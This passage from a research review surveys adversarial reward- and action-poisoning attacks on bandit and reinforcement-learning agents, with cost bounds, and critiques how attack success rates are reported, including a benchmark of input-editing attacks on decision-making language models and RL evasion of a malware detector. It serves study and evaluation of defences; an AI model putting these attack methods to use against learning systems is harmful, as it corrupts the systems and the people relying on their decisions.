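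*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which arm the learner picked and the reward it earned, and can change that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to settle on a target arm that isn't the best one. The attack succeeds if the learner picks the target in all but a vanishing share of the $T$ rounds. The attack's cost is the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards.

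### The oracle attack

Here "oracle attack" is the researchers' own term, for an attack that uses the true average reward of every arm. Write $\mu_i$ for the average of arm $i$ and $\mu_*$ for that of the target. Whenever the learner picks another arm, the attacker subtracts

$$\Delta_i=\max(\mu_i-\mu_*+\xi,\;0)$$

from the reward, where $\xi$ is a small margin. Every other arm then looks at least $\xi$ worse than the target. The attacker could raise the target's rewards instead, but it would then have to pay in almost every round.

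The attack is cheap because a good learner rarely picks arms that look bad. A learner's regret is the reward it loses, on average, by not always picking the best arm. Suppose its regret in the altered problem is at most $C\ln T$, as it is for many standard algorithms. Each pick of a non-target arm adds at least $\xi$ to that regret, so the learner makes at most $C\ln T/\xi$ such picks on average. The attacker pays only for those picks, so

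$$\text{expected cost}\;\le\;\frac{C\ln T}{\xi}\,\max_i\Delta_i.$$

The attacker doesn't need to know how the learner works. Its privileged information is entirely about the task.

### Estimating the averages

An attacker who doesn't know the arms' average rewards could subtract the same guessed amount from the reward each time the victim picks an arm other than the target. If the guess is smaller than the largest gap between another arm's average and the target's, some other arm still looks best and the attack fails. If the guess is too large, the attacker changes the rewards more than necessary.

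A better method is to learn the gaps. The attacker sees each reward before changing it, so it can keep its own averages, $\hat\mu_i$. After $n$ picks of an arm, the true average is within

$$\beta(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{\pi^2Kn^2}{3\delta}}$$

of the observed one, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for all arms in all rounds. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, use it in an attack called ACE (adaptive attack by constant estimation), which subtracts the largest gap that is still plausible:

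$$\max\big(\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_*+\beta(n_i)+\beta(n_*),\;0\big).$$

Suppose there are two arms with average rewards of 1 and 0, the target is the worse arm, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. Suppose also that under either attack, the learner has picked the better arm about $1+\ln t$ times by round $t$, which is about 12 times in 100,000 rounds and 17 times in 10 million.

| Attack | Cost over 100,000 rounds | Cost over 10 million rounds |
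|---|---|---|
| Oracle, with a margin of 0.1 | 13.2 | 18.7 |
| ACE | 15.2 | 20.8 |

ACE subtracts 1.62 on average the first time, when it has seen each arm once, and 1.13 the twelfth time. Because it doesn't know the arms' averages, it subtracts about 2 more in total than the oracle in both runs, while the learner loses a reward of 1 in almost every round. How large that difference is relative to the oracle's total depends on how far apart the arms are. If the better arm's average were only 0.1, the oracle would subtract 2.4 in total over 100,000 rounds and ACE about 4.4.

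Liu and Shroff prove that ACE's cost is at most of the order of

$$\sum_{i\ne *}\big(\max(\mu_i-\mu_*,0)+4\beta(1)\big)\ln T.$$

They call the extra term bounded, but it grows with $\ln T$, as the oracle's cost does. It is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if the attacker had seen each arm only once before every attack. In the example, $4\beta(1)$ is 1.25 per pick, or 15 over 12 picks, whereas ACE's cost exceeds the true gaps by about 3.2 in total.

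Jun and colleagues get a smaller extra term against $\epsilon$-greedy, a learner that usually picks the arm with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. The term grows only with $\sqrt{\ln T}$, so its share of the total shrinks as the run gets longer. In a simulation where the target arm was worse by 0.1, the attacked learner picked it in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

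### Knowing the learner's algorithm

Another popular algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), gives rarely tried arms a bonus. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the learner picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}.$$

The algorithm therefore picks an arm that looks worse by $\xi$ about $9\sigma^2\ln T/\xi^2$ times. In the example with averages of 1 and 0, a margin of 0.1 leads to about 104 picks in 100,000 rounds, and the oracle has to change rewards by a total of about 114. With a margin of 1.02, the arm is picked about once and the total change is about 2. An attacker who knows the algorithm and the length of the run can choose the larger margin, which reduces the total change by far more than having to estimate the averages adds to it.

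Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB works without knowing the averages. If the attacker knows the length of the run, $T$, in advance, the cost grows with $\sqrt{\ln T}$, more slowly than the oracle attack's $\ln T$. They conclude that an attack designed for one algorithm can beat the oracle attack, but the oracle attack they compare against uses neither the learner's algorithm nor $T$. Their supplement shows that an oracle who sets the margin using both also reduces the growth in cost to $\sqrt{\ln T}$.

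Liu and Shroff's simulations also show that knowing the algorithm helps the attacker. ACE, which works against any low-regret learner, had a slightly higher attack cost than Jun and colleagues' attack on $\epsilon$-greedy and a much higher one than their attack on UCB. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that the minimum attack cost against UCB is of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$, up to factors of $\ln\ln T$.

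### Limits on the guarantee

These attacks assume that the attacker can change a reward by any amount. If the reward is a click, worth 0 or 1, subtracting 1.62 would reveal the attack. Q-Incept had a similar limit on its false rewards.

The guarantee also depends on the learner. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that an attacker who can change the rewards by a total of $B$ can force regret of order $KB$ on any learner. It also gives algorithms whose added regret under attack is close to this limit. Against these algorithms, an attacker with a small fixed budget can't make the learner lose reward in almost every round. This is consistent with the results for the oracle attack. A learner can protect itself by testing each arm for longer, because the attacker then has to falsify more rewards and needs a larger budget to succeed.

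In an adversarial bandit, the rewards don't have to follow fixed averages, so even an oracle may have no averages to know. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can still make any low-regret learner pick the target in almost every round, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than $T$.

### Replacing actions in tasks with several steps

Bandits have no states, so a choice affects only the current reward. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, instead study tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy while replacing as few of its actions as possible. It can replace an action before it takes effect, but can't alter the rewards or states directly. The learner doesn't notice the replacement, so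 it attributes the outcome to the action it chose.

One obvious attack swaps the target action with the best action whenever the learner chooses either. The learner comes to believe that the target action is best, but the attacker then has to replace the learner's choice almost every time. The learner still gets the reward of the best action, so the attack does little harm.

Liu and Lai's white-box attacker changes the learner's action only when it differs from the target action, and then substitutes the action with the lowest value under the target policy. The attack requires this worst action to be strictly worse than the target action in every state. The smallest difference in value between the two across all states is the minimum gap, $\Delta_{\min}$. In the toy problem, an attacker who wants the learner to end the game at Start has no worse action to substitute when the learner chooses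 to go to Prosper. If a third action ended the game with a reward of 0.5, the attacker could target that action instead, with a gap of 0.5 at Start.

The cost follows from the same argument as in bandits. From the learner's point of view, each choice of a non-target action now loses at least $\Delta_{\min}$. If the learner's regret over $T$ steps is at most $R(T)$, then

$$\text{expected cost}\;\le\;\frac{R(T)}{\Delta_{\min}}.$$

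For example, if the regret is at most 100 and the gap is 0.5, the attacker replaces at most 200 actions on average, no matter how long the run is.

The white-box attacker needs the task's rewards and transition probabilities to find the worst actions. Liu and Lai's black-box attack, LCB-H, estimates the values from the states, actions and rewards it observes. It substitutes the action with the smallest lower confidence bound, the lowest value consistent with its data. Its attack cost is at most of order $H\,R(T)+SAH^4\ln(SAT)$, where $R(T)$ is the learner's regret and the second term grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. The learner must also have low dynamic regret, which compares its policy with the best one for each episode, because the attacker's substitutions change as its estimates improve.

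These formulas are upper bounds on the two costs, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the access gap. They show, however, that the gap can't grow faster than the black-box bound.

### Continuous actions

A robot's controls can take infinitely many values, so an attacker can't test every action. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count the attack as successful in a state if the learner's action is within a chosen distance of the target action. Their oracle attacker replaces any action outside this target set with the worst possible action, whose value it works out from full knowledge of the task. With probability at least $1-\delta_2$, it replaces at most

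$$\frac{R+2H^2\sqrt{R\ln(1/\delta_2)}}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

actions, where $R$ is the learner's regret. The minimum gap must again be positive. It is now the smallest difference between the value of the best policy within the target set and that of the worst action.

The black-box attacker, LCBT, divides the range of actions into a tree of smaller and smaller intervals. It keeps a lower confidence bound on the value of each interval and picks a replacement action from the interval that looks worst. It splits an interval in two after testing it often enough, so it searches most finely around the worst actions. It also divides the states into $M$ regions and treats states in the same region as alike.

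Let $\lambda$ be the limit on the error that this grouping of states causes, and let $g=\Delta_{\min}-2\lambda$. With probability at least $1-\delta_1-\delta_2$, LCBT replaces at most

$$\frac{2\big(D+2H^2\sqrt{D\ln(1/\delta_2)}\big)}{g}+\frac{18MH^2\ln(2MHN^2/\delta_1)\sum_h|\mathcal T_h|}{g^2}$$

actions over $N$ episodes, where $D$ is the dynamic regret and $|\mathcal T_h|$ is the number of intervals in the tree for step $h$. The first part resembles the oracle's limit, and the second pays for finding the worst action. The proof assumes that values change smoothly with the state and the action, and that the regions are small enough for $g$ to be positive. The attacker therefore has to choose the regions without knowing the gap they must be small enough to suit.

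Each tree grows at most in proportion to $N^E$, where $E$ is below 1, so the share of the run spent searching approaches zero as the run gets longer. With Luo and colleagues' settings, $E$ is 1/3 for one-dimensional actions, 1/2 for two dimensions and 5/7 for five, so the missing information takes more searching to find when actions have more dimensions.

The theorem is too weak to explain the paper's own experiments. In the simplest experiment, a slider moves along a rail for 30,000 episodes of 10 steps each, and the attacker divides the states into 16 regions. Even with the smallest possible trees and a gap of 1, the largest that the theorem's assumptions allow, the search term exceeds 20 million. The learner took only 300,000 steps, so the theorem would hold even if the attacker replaced every action.

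Luo and colleagues plot the simulated costs without giving numbers. Under both attacks the cost grew more slowly than the number of steps, and they report that LCBT became nearly as efficient as the oracle after some exploration. They do give numbers for how often the trained learner's action fell within the target set, and the table shows these after the longest training for each task. DDPG and TD3, like PPO, are standard learning algorithms.

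| Task | Learner | Oracle attack | LCBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider, one-dimensional actions | DDPG | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Slider, one-dimensional actions | PPO | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Vehicle, two-dimensional actions | DDPG | 77.5% | 70.7% |
| Vehicle, two-dimensional actions | TD3 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Five-dimensional version | DDPG | 88.1% | 64.6% |
| Five-dimensional version | TD3 | 98.3% | 97.4% |

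In the theorems, both attackers eventually succeed against a learner with low enough regret, so knowing the task only reduces the attack cost. Most of the simulations fit this, but against DDPG in five dimensions the oracle attack was also 23 points more successful. DDPG may not have had the low regret that the theorems assume, since even the oracle attack often missed its target. The black-box attacker may also have needed more than its 800,000 steps to search five dimensions, and the theorems only guarantee that it succeeds eventually.

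### An attack that can do without the dynamics

An attacker who only wants the victim to do badly may not need to estimate the task. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) studies a victim that trains in a falsified version of its environment. The victim knows how the attack works and how likely each possible true environment is. The attacker falsifies the environment at random, because the victim could undo a fixed change, such as always swapping left and right.

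Suppose there are two equally likely environments, and the attacker tosses a coin to decide which one the victim sees in training, regardless of which is real. The victim cannot learn from training which one is real, so it has to choose a policy that does reasonably well in both. In an example with three states and three actions, the victim lost about 44.3% of the value it could otherwise have achieved.

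Lu and colleagues call this a rate-distortion attack, after the branch of information theory that studies how much information a distorted signal still carries. They prove that the victim's regret is at least

$$\zeta P_e,$$

where $P_e$ is the probability that the victim's best guess about the true environment is wrong, and $\zeta$ is the least it can lose by not using that environment's best policy. With six equally likely environments and no information, $P_e$ is 5/6. The bound holds whatever defence the victim uses, provided that each environment has a different best policy.

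The attacker can do this without knowing the transition probabilities. It randomly shuffles the names of the states before training and reports each state under its new name. With three states, there are six possible shuffles.

However, shuffling can only hide differences between environments that are relabelled versions of one another, as all six were in the paper's test. If the victim were trying to learn whether the floor was slippery, it could still tell from how often its moves went wrong. The attack as described also leaves the rewards unchanged. In the test, they were 1.0 to 1.3 in one state, 2.0 to 2.3 in another and 3.0 to 3.3 in the third, so a victim that knew the reward function could have used them to undo the shuffling.

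The attacker also has to alter the observations throughout training, so the tampering grows in proportion to the length of training. The oracle attacker in the two-armed example changed only 12 rewards in 100,000 rounds.

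## How reported attack success rates mislead

The bandit proofs use an exact definition of success, but experimenters have to choose their own. They also decide which trials to count, how long to train each attack and what to compare it with. These choices can make access to the victim appear to affect success when it doesn't, or hide a real effect.

### What counts as success

"Success" can mean that the victim changed its action, lost the episode, earned less reward or took an action that the attacker had chosen in advance. An attack can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues studied an attacker who could only watch recorded games. The attacker trained a surrogate on 500 games to predict a victim's next actions, then used it to compute changes to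 the screen image. In Space Invaders, altering a single image changed one agent's action at that step in 93% of trials. But when the attack continued through the game, it lowered the score hardly more than random noise of the same size. An oracle attack could therefore raise the rate of changed actions by at most 7 percentage points, but it might reduce the score much further.

Draws cause a similar problem in two-player games. Suppose a non-oracle attacker wins 40 of 100 games and draws 40, while an oracle attacker wins 70 and draws 10. The oracle attacker's success rate is 30 points higher if success means winning, but the two rates are the same if success means stopping the victim from winning.

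Combined measures can hide these differences. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, attacked simulated cars as they turned left at a junction or merged onto a main road. One of their six measures, attack efficiency, is

$$\text{collision rate}\times e^{-0.05\,n},$$

where $n$ is the average number of times the attacker interferes. An attack that causes collisions in 60% of episodes by interfering 10 times scores 0.36. One that causes collisions in 50% by interfering 3 times scores 0.43. The ranking depends on the constant 0.05, which the researchers chose. They also report the collision rate and the number of attacks separately, so readers can draw their own conclusions.

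*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on language models that answer a question with a probability, an option or a level instead of text. The company TypeSafe trained the main one, Jev, with reinforcement learning, but Jev makes single decisions and doesn't act in an environment. All the attacks are black-box, so the benchmark doesn't measure what greater access to the victim adds, but its counting is unusually careful.

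The attacks turned 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones. But many services execute a decision only if the model is confident and send the rest to a person. For questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack, 13.8% of attacked requests led to a wrong decision with confidence of at least 0.8, which such a service would execute. Its operator would probably care more about the 13.8%. Researchers comparing two levels of access should choose the measure closest to the harm that concerns them and use it for both attacks.

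### Which trials to count

Some papers calculate attack success rates over all episodes, while others exclude those the victim would have failed without an attack. Both methods are correct, but their results can't be compared directly. Suppose a victim plays the same 100 episodes three times. It fails 20 without an attack, 60 under a non-oracle attack and 80 under an oracle attack, and the same 20 are among the failures each time. Over all 100 episodes, the attacks' success rates are 60% and 80%, a gap of 20 points. Over the 80 episodes the victim would not have failed without an attack, they are 50% and 75%, a gap of 25 points.

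The non-oracle attack caused 40 failures and the oracle attack caused 60, so the non-oracle attack achieves 67% of what the oracle attack does. Dividing the raw rates (60/80) overstates this share as 75%.

Leaving out the episodes that the victim lost without an attack removes its ordinary failures from the success rate only if it would lose the same episodes again. Suppose instead that it has a 20% chance of failing any episode on every attempt. Out of 100 episodes, it would win about 80 without an attack and then lose about 16 of those 80 on a second attempt, so an attack that did nothing would appear to succeed 20% of the time.

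Hu and colleagues repeated their tests to guard against chance errors. A question counted only if Jev answered it correctly in both early calls and in at least two of three later ones. An attack succeeded if at least two of three attacked answers were wrong. Without an attack, Jev got 4 of 2,388 calls on these questions wrong, or 0.17%, so chance errors explain almost none of the 46.3%.

An edit can also change the correct answer, in which case a changed decision isn't a mistake. Language models reviewed the edits and removed 28% of them for this reason or because they broke a simple rule. The reported success depends heavily on how the remaining and removed edits enter the calculation:

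| What Hu and colleagues count | Success |
|---|---|
| Edits that passed the review | 46.3% |
| The same, with removed edits counted as failures | 32.3% |
| All edits, without the review | 55.1% |
| Questions on which at least one attack worked | 91.5% |

The last figure is so high because most questions were tested with several attacks. An oracle attacker that tried twelve attacks per episode would have a similar advantage over a non-oracle attacker that tried one.

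The review could bias the 46.3% success rate in either direction. Its strictest stage checked only edits that had fooled at least one model, so failed edits that had changed the correct answer could stay in the denominator and lower the rate. But the strict reviewer agreed with another model's labels in only 74% of 50 test cases, so some false successes probably remain and raise it.

Hu and colleagues also tried the edits developed against Jev on eight other models, without further search, and succeeded 34.0% to 51.7% of the time. Some of these rates are higher than Jev's, but they don't show that the attacks work better without access, because the models differ in how easy they are to fool and in which questions they answer correctly to begin with. To measure what access adds, researchers need to run the attacks with and without access on the same victim and count the same trials. Hu and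 colleagues matched the trials when they compared two versions of another model. The success rates were 46.4% and 46.0% on each version's own questions, and both were 45.7% on the 4,380 edits that counted for both versions.

Reward earned before an attack begins can also distort the result. Zhao's attacker had to record part of the game before it could attack. In Cartpole, where the victim earns a point for each step it keeps a pole balanced, the recording took 50 steps. An oracle that attacked from the first step could lower the score by up to 50 points more simply by starting earlier. For a fair comparison, both attacks should start at the same step.

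### What random noise achieves

A crafted attack should do more damage than random noise of the same size, but studies often don't test this. Zhao and colleagues tested it with the sign method and a version that repeats it in small steps. They attacked Cartpole agents trained with DQN, A2C or Rainbow (an extension of DQN), and DQN agents playing Space Invaders and Pong. Neither attack lowered scores significantly more than noise did.

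In ordinary play, the surrogates had predicted the victims' next actions correctly 86% to 97% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the attack pushes a victim into unfamiliar states, where the surrogate has no recordings to learn from. They argue that noise should be the standard baseline for attacks on reinforcement-learning agents. This baseline matters even for white-box attacks, because noise did more damage than the critic attack to half of the 28 victims in the simulated-robot tests.

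In the example with 100 episodes, suppose random noise makes the victim fail in 50. The oracle attack then raises the failure rate by 30 percentage points over noise, and the non-oracle attack raises it by only 10, or 33% of the oracle attack's gain. Without the noise test, that share appeared to be 67%.

Zhao and colleagues don't apply this baseline to their own delayed attack, which alters one image to change the victim's action several steps later. Against an A2C agent in Space Invaders, the repeated version changed the later action in 84% of trials, on average, for delays of one to nine steps. But any alteration that changes the course of the game will change many later actions. Space Invaders has six actions, and if the victim used them equally often, its actions in two unrelated games would differ at a given step five times out of six (83%), so random noise might do just as well as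 the attack.

Attackers that learn by trial and error need a different baseline: an attacker that acts at random. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that use deep reinforcement learning for security tasks, such as getting malware past a detector. They excluded work on attacking reinforcement-learning agents themselves. In half of the papers reviewed, the evidence did not fully show that success came from what the agent had learned rather than from the actions and information available to it.

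McFadden and colleagues also tested attackers with different levels of access. Each agent edited the record of a malicious program's behaviour until a detector classified the program as harmless. Some agents could see the detector's internal state, others could not, and a third group made random edits. Random edits already worked well. Trained agents could do better, but those that saw the internal state did not reliably beat those that didn't. The victim was a malware detector, but the design would suit the experiments in this report because the attackers have the same actions and different information, and the random attacker shows how much the actions achieve alone.

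An attack on a defended victim should be measured against the same defended victim without an attack. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested combinations of attacks and defences on agents that land a spacecraft or drive on a highway. Its score compares the victim's return over several perturbation sizes with that of the undisturbed, undefended victim, so 1 means no damage. Under three gradient attacks, an undefended DQN lander scored 0.79, 0.85 and 0.92. When a detector replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones, the lander scored about −2 under every attack. The detector itself almost certainly caused most of the damage, but a comparison with the undefended lander would make all three attacks look devastating.

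Ratios like this also become unreliable when the victim plays badly. The PPO lander played about as well as a random policy, and its ratios rose to between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack. A chance gain of 4 raises the ratio to 1.4 if the victim's normal return is 10, but only to 1.01 if it is 270. Mohan and colleagues rightly warn against treating the PPO lander's ratios as evidence of robustness.

### Unequal budgets

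Two attackers with identical access can have very different success rates if one searches more. On a sample of 465 question-attack pairs, the first edit that Hu and colleagues generated fooled Jev 13.1% of the time. Including searches that ended within 24 queries raised the rate to 29.0%, and the full search reached 43.2%. A paper that gave its oracle attack the full search and its non-oracle attack a single attempt could therefore report a 30-point gap unrelated to the oracle's information.

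Attacks also differ in how many queries they need. Successful edits that added arguments or commands took a median of 24 queries, while successful changes to individual characters took a median of 578. With a limit of 100 queries, more than half of the successful character attacks would have run out of queries before succeeding. A graph of success against the number of queries is therefore more informative than a success rate at a single budget, which can favour one method.

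Comparing attackers after equal training time can mislead if some also benefit from earlier training. Fan and colleagues trained every attacker for 512,000 steps, but some also learned from an expert policy that the researchers had trained on 250,000 examples from earlier attackers. The two existing methods that used the expert had collision rates about 7% higher, on average, than the attacker without one. Part of this gain may come from the extra training behind the examples. The researchers could test this by giving the attacker without an expert as many additional steps as the earlier attackers used.

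Tuning is harder to equalise because papers often don't describe it. McFadden and colleagues found that 45 of the 66 papers they reviewed gave incomplete training settings or none. In their own experiment with an agent that defends a computer network, changing one setting, such as the learning rate, made a large difference to the result. If researchers try 50 settings for a new white-box attack but use the default settings for the black-box control, the access gap includes the benefit of tuning. They should try the same number of settings for each attack and report that number.

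White-box and black-box attacks use different resources, so matching them on one budget can still leave them unequal on others. A gradient attack may need few queries but a lot of computation for each, while an attack learned by trial and error may need millions of steps that each take little computation. If researchers report steps, queries and computation separately, a developer can look at whichever one an outside attacker would run out of first.

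### Ceilings and floors

If an oracle attack and a non-oracle attack both succeed in every trial, the access gap is zero, however much the access helped. Suppose the oracle attack needs a perturbation size of 0.002 to make the victim fail half its episodes, and the non-oracle attack needs 0.01, which is five times as large. At 0.05, both may succeed every time, so the results at that size would not show this difference. The backdoor attacks on Atari had this problem because almost all of their success rates were close to 100%.

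The remedy is to test each attack at several budgets and compare the budgets needed to reach the same success rate. For example, the repeated version of Zhao's delayed attack changed a Rainbow agent's later actions in Pong only 6% to 28% of the time with a limit of 0.3 per pixel. With limits above 0.7, success exceeded 70% for every agent and game.

Averaging over several budgets loses this information again. Mohan and colleagues used five perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05 and reported the area under the resulting curve. If an attack does nothing at sizes up to 0.025 but removes the whole return at 0.05, the victim scores 0.75, assuming straight lines join the points. An attack that removes a quarter of the return at every size above zero gives almost the same score, 0.76. A developer who expects perturbations of at most 0.025 can't tell from the score that the first attack would do no harm.

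For some victims, attacks will show no difference in success at any budget. The PPO highway driver scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and defence. A driver that takes the same action whatever it observes would produce this result, and no attack on its observations could affect it, even with full access. Before comparing attacks, researchers should check that changing the observations can change the victim's behaviour.

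### Few runs and selected results

Two runs of the same training method can produce attackers of very different strength. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers and found no adequate analysis of this variation in 44 of them. They recommend at least 5 training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

Even 20 runs may not be enough. In one of the review's own experiments, an agent built strings of code to exploit weaknesses in websites. In the original version of the task, the agent saw the same state for several kinds of string. When McFadden and colleagues gave each kind its own state, the share of weaknesses found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, averaged over 20 runs. This resembles an access comparison, because only the attacker's information changed. But the 95% intervals for the two averages were 59.4–90.9% and 76.7–94.0%. If the runs were independent, the interval for the difference is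 about −7 to 28 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

A common rule of thumb shows how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two groups of runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, each group needs about

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

runs. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a 10-point access gap takes 64 runs of each attack. Five runs of each can reliably detect only gaps of about 36 points or more, which is why Q-Incept's five runs on Highway Merge left so much doubt about the oracle's advantage.

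More test episodes can't replace more training runs, because episodes played by the same attacker share its strengths and faults. Benchmark questions can be related too. One of Hu and colleagues' attacks, which reorders the evidence in a question, succeeded on 72% of 25 questions. The questions came from at most five scenarios, so Hu and colleagues resampled whole scenarios and got an interval of 33% to 100%. Treating the questions as independent would have given a rough 95% interval of 54% to 90%.

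Reporting only the best attacker makes success rates more misleading. Suppose the success rates of trained attackers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of 5 attackers will be about 12 points above the mean, and the best of 50 about 22. A paper that reports the best of 50 white-box attackers and the best of 5 black-box ones would show a gap of about 11 points even if access made no difference.

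Reporting the best of several attackers is reasonable when a developer wants to know how badly a victim can fail. But to measure how much access adds, researchers have to choose from the same number of attackers at each level of access. They should also test the chosen attackers on new episodes, since their first results may have been partly luck.

Selection can make victims look better too. Mohan and colleagues summarise each agent's training by its best stretch of 200 episodes. The PPO lander scored 122.5 on this measure, from which a reader could hardly have predicted that it would play almost at random in the tests.

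Reported success rates also depend on when the attack is tested. In McFadden and colleagues' network-defence experiment, two of the four training settings had levelled off by 2.5 million steps, while the other two were still improving. White-box attackers often learn faster, as they did in simulated football, so their advantage can look larger in an early test than in a late one. Researchers can avoid choosing a test time by publishing the whole learning curve, or they can at least fix the time before they see the results.

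### When the better-informed attack does worse

A white-box attack is not the best available if a black-box attack with no more data or budget beats it by more than chance could explain.

A masked gradient is one possible cause of a misleading success rate. Some defences make the victim's gradients useless without making the victim much harder to fool. One of the defences in *RoAd-RL* rounds each number in the observation to one of 16 levels. A very small change usually leaves the rounded number unchanged, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. A black-box attacker who tries larger changes, or who takes gradients from a surrogate without rounding, may still succeed.

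The measured access gap would then be negative. A developer who ran only the gradient attack would see it fail and might conclude that the victim was robust. The white-box attacker can repair the attack by leaving out the rounding step when computing the gradient, much as attackers on DQN agents replace the choice of the highest Q-value with a softmax. The white-box attacker should also try every attack the black-box attacker used, and the oracle's result is the best result from all of these attacks.

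The same reasoning can reveal weak attacks at a single level of access. On the DQN lander, the one-step sign method reduced the score to 0.79, while a ten-step version with the same limit reduced it only to 0.85. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step was enough to push observations across sensitive decision boundaries. That would explain why the one-step attack worked, but not why the ten-step attack did worse, because the ten-step attacker could have chosen the same final observation.

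Step size may be the reason. By default, each of the ten steps moves a number by a tenth of the limit. If the gradient for that number points up in seven steps and down in three, the number ends only four-tenths of the limit from where it began, whereas the one-step attack always moves it the full distance. Both attacks are also designed to increase the policy's loss, which isn't the same as reducing the victim's return. On the SAC lander, the ten-step attack was much stronger, with a score of 0.59 against the one-step attack's 0.97.

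A larger perturbation limit should never weaken the best attack. Yet when Fan and colleagues doubled the limit in the merging task, their expert attacker's collision rate fell from 16% to 8% with up to four perturbations per episode, and from 53% to 46% with up to seven. Whether this was due to chance or a poorly trained expert, the results at the larger limit are weak evidence of the worst a white-box attacker could do.

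### Defences tested only against older attacks

The attacks in *RoAd-RL* compute each perturbation from the policy network, without accounting for the defence that processes the observation afterwards. The most reliable defence for the landers averages the last three observations, which raised the SAC lander's score under the ten-step attack from 0.59 to 0.75. But an attacker who knew about the averaging could push three consecutive observations in the same direction, and the average would move as far as each of them. The score of 0.75 therefore applies only to an attack that doesn't anticipate the defence.

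Testing against scripted opponents can also make an agent look more robust than it is. McFadden and colleagues trained a network defender against an attacker that headed straight for the most important server. The defender scored −19 against this attacker, where 0 is the best possible score, but −104 against one that tried to take over the whole network on the way.

If researchers reuse old attacks on a defended victim, the gap between white-box and black-box success rates can change for reasons unrelated to access. A black-box attacker that trains against the defended victim adapts to the defence automatically. A white-box attack designed for the undefended network may not adapt, which would make access to the victim seem useless. If the researchers redesign only the white-box attack, access will seem more useful than it is.

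Oracle and non-oracle attackers should have the same time and compute to develop new attacks against the defended victim. New attacks can completely change the result, as a retrained attack did against a defended KataGo. Papers should also state whether each attacker knows how the defence works, because that knowledge is a form of access.

### What a fair comparison should report

A comparison of attacks with different access to the same victim should report:

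- what counts as success, and how the attacks affect the victim's return or results as well as its actions;
- what each attacker knows, including any knowledge of a defence, and what it can change;
- which trials count, and how often the victim fails them without an attack;
- how well random noise or random actions do with the same budget;
- success at several perturbation sizes, with the steps, queries, computing and tuning behind each attack, including any earlier training;
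- the number of independent training runs, an interval for the access gap, and how the researchers chose the attackers and test times;
- whether the oracle attacker also tried the non-oracle attack;
- for a defended victim, the results of attacks developed against that defence.
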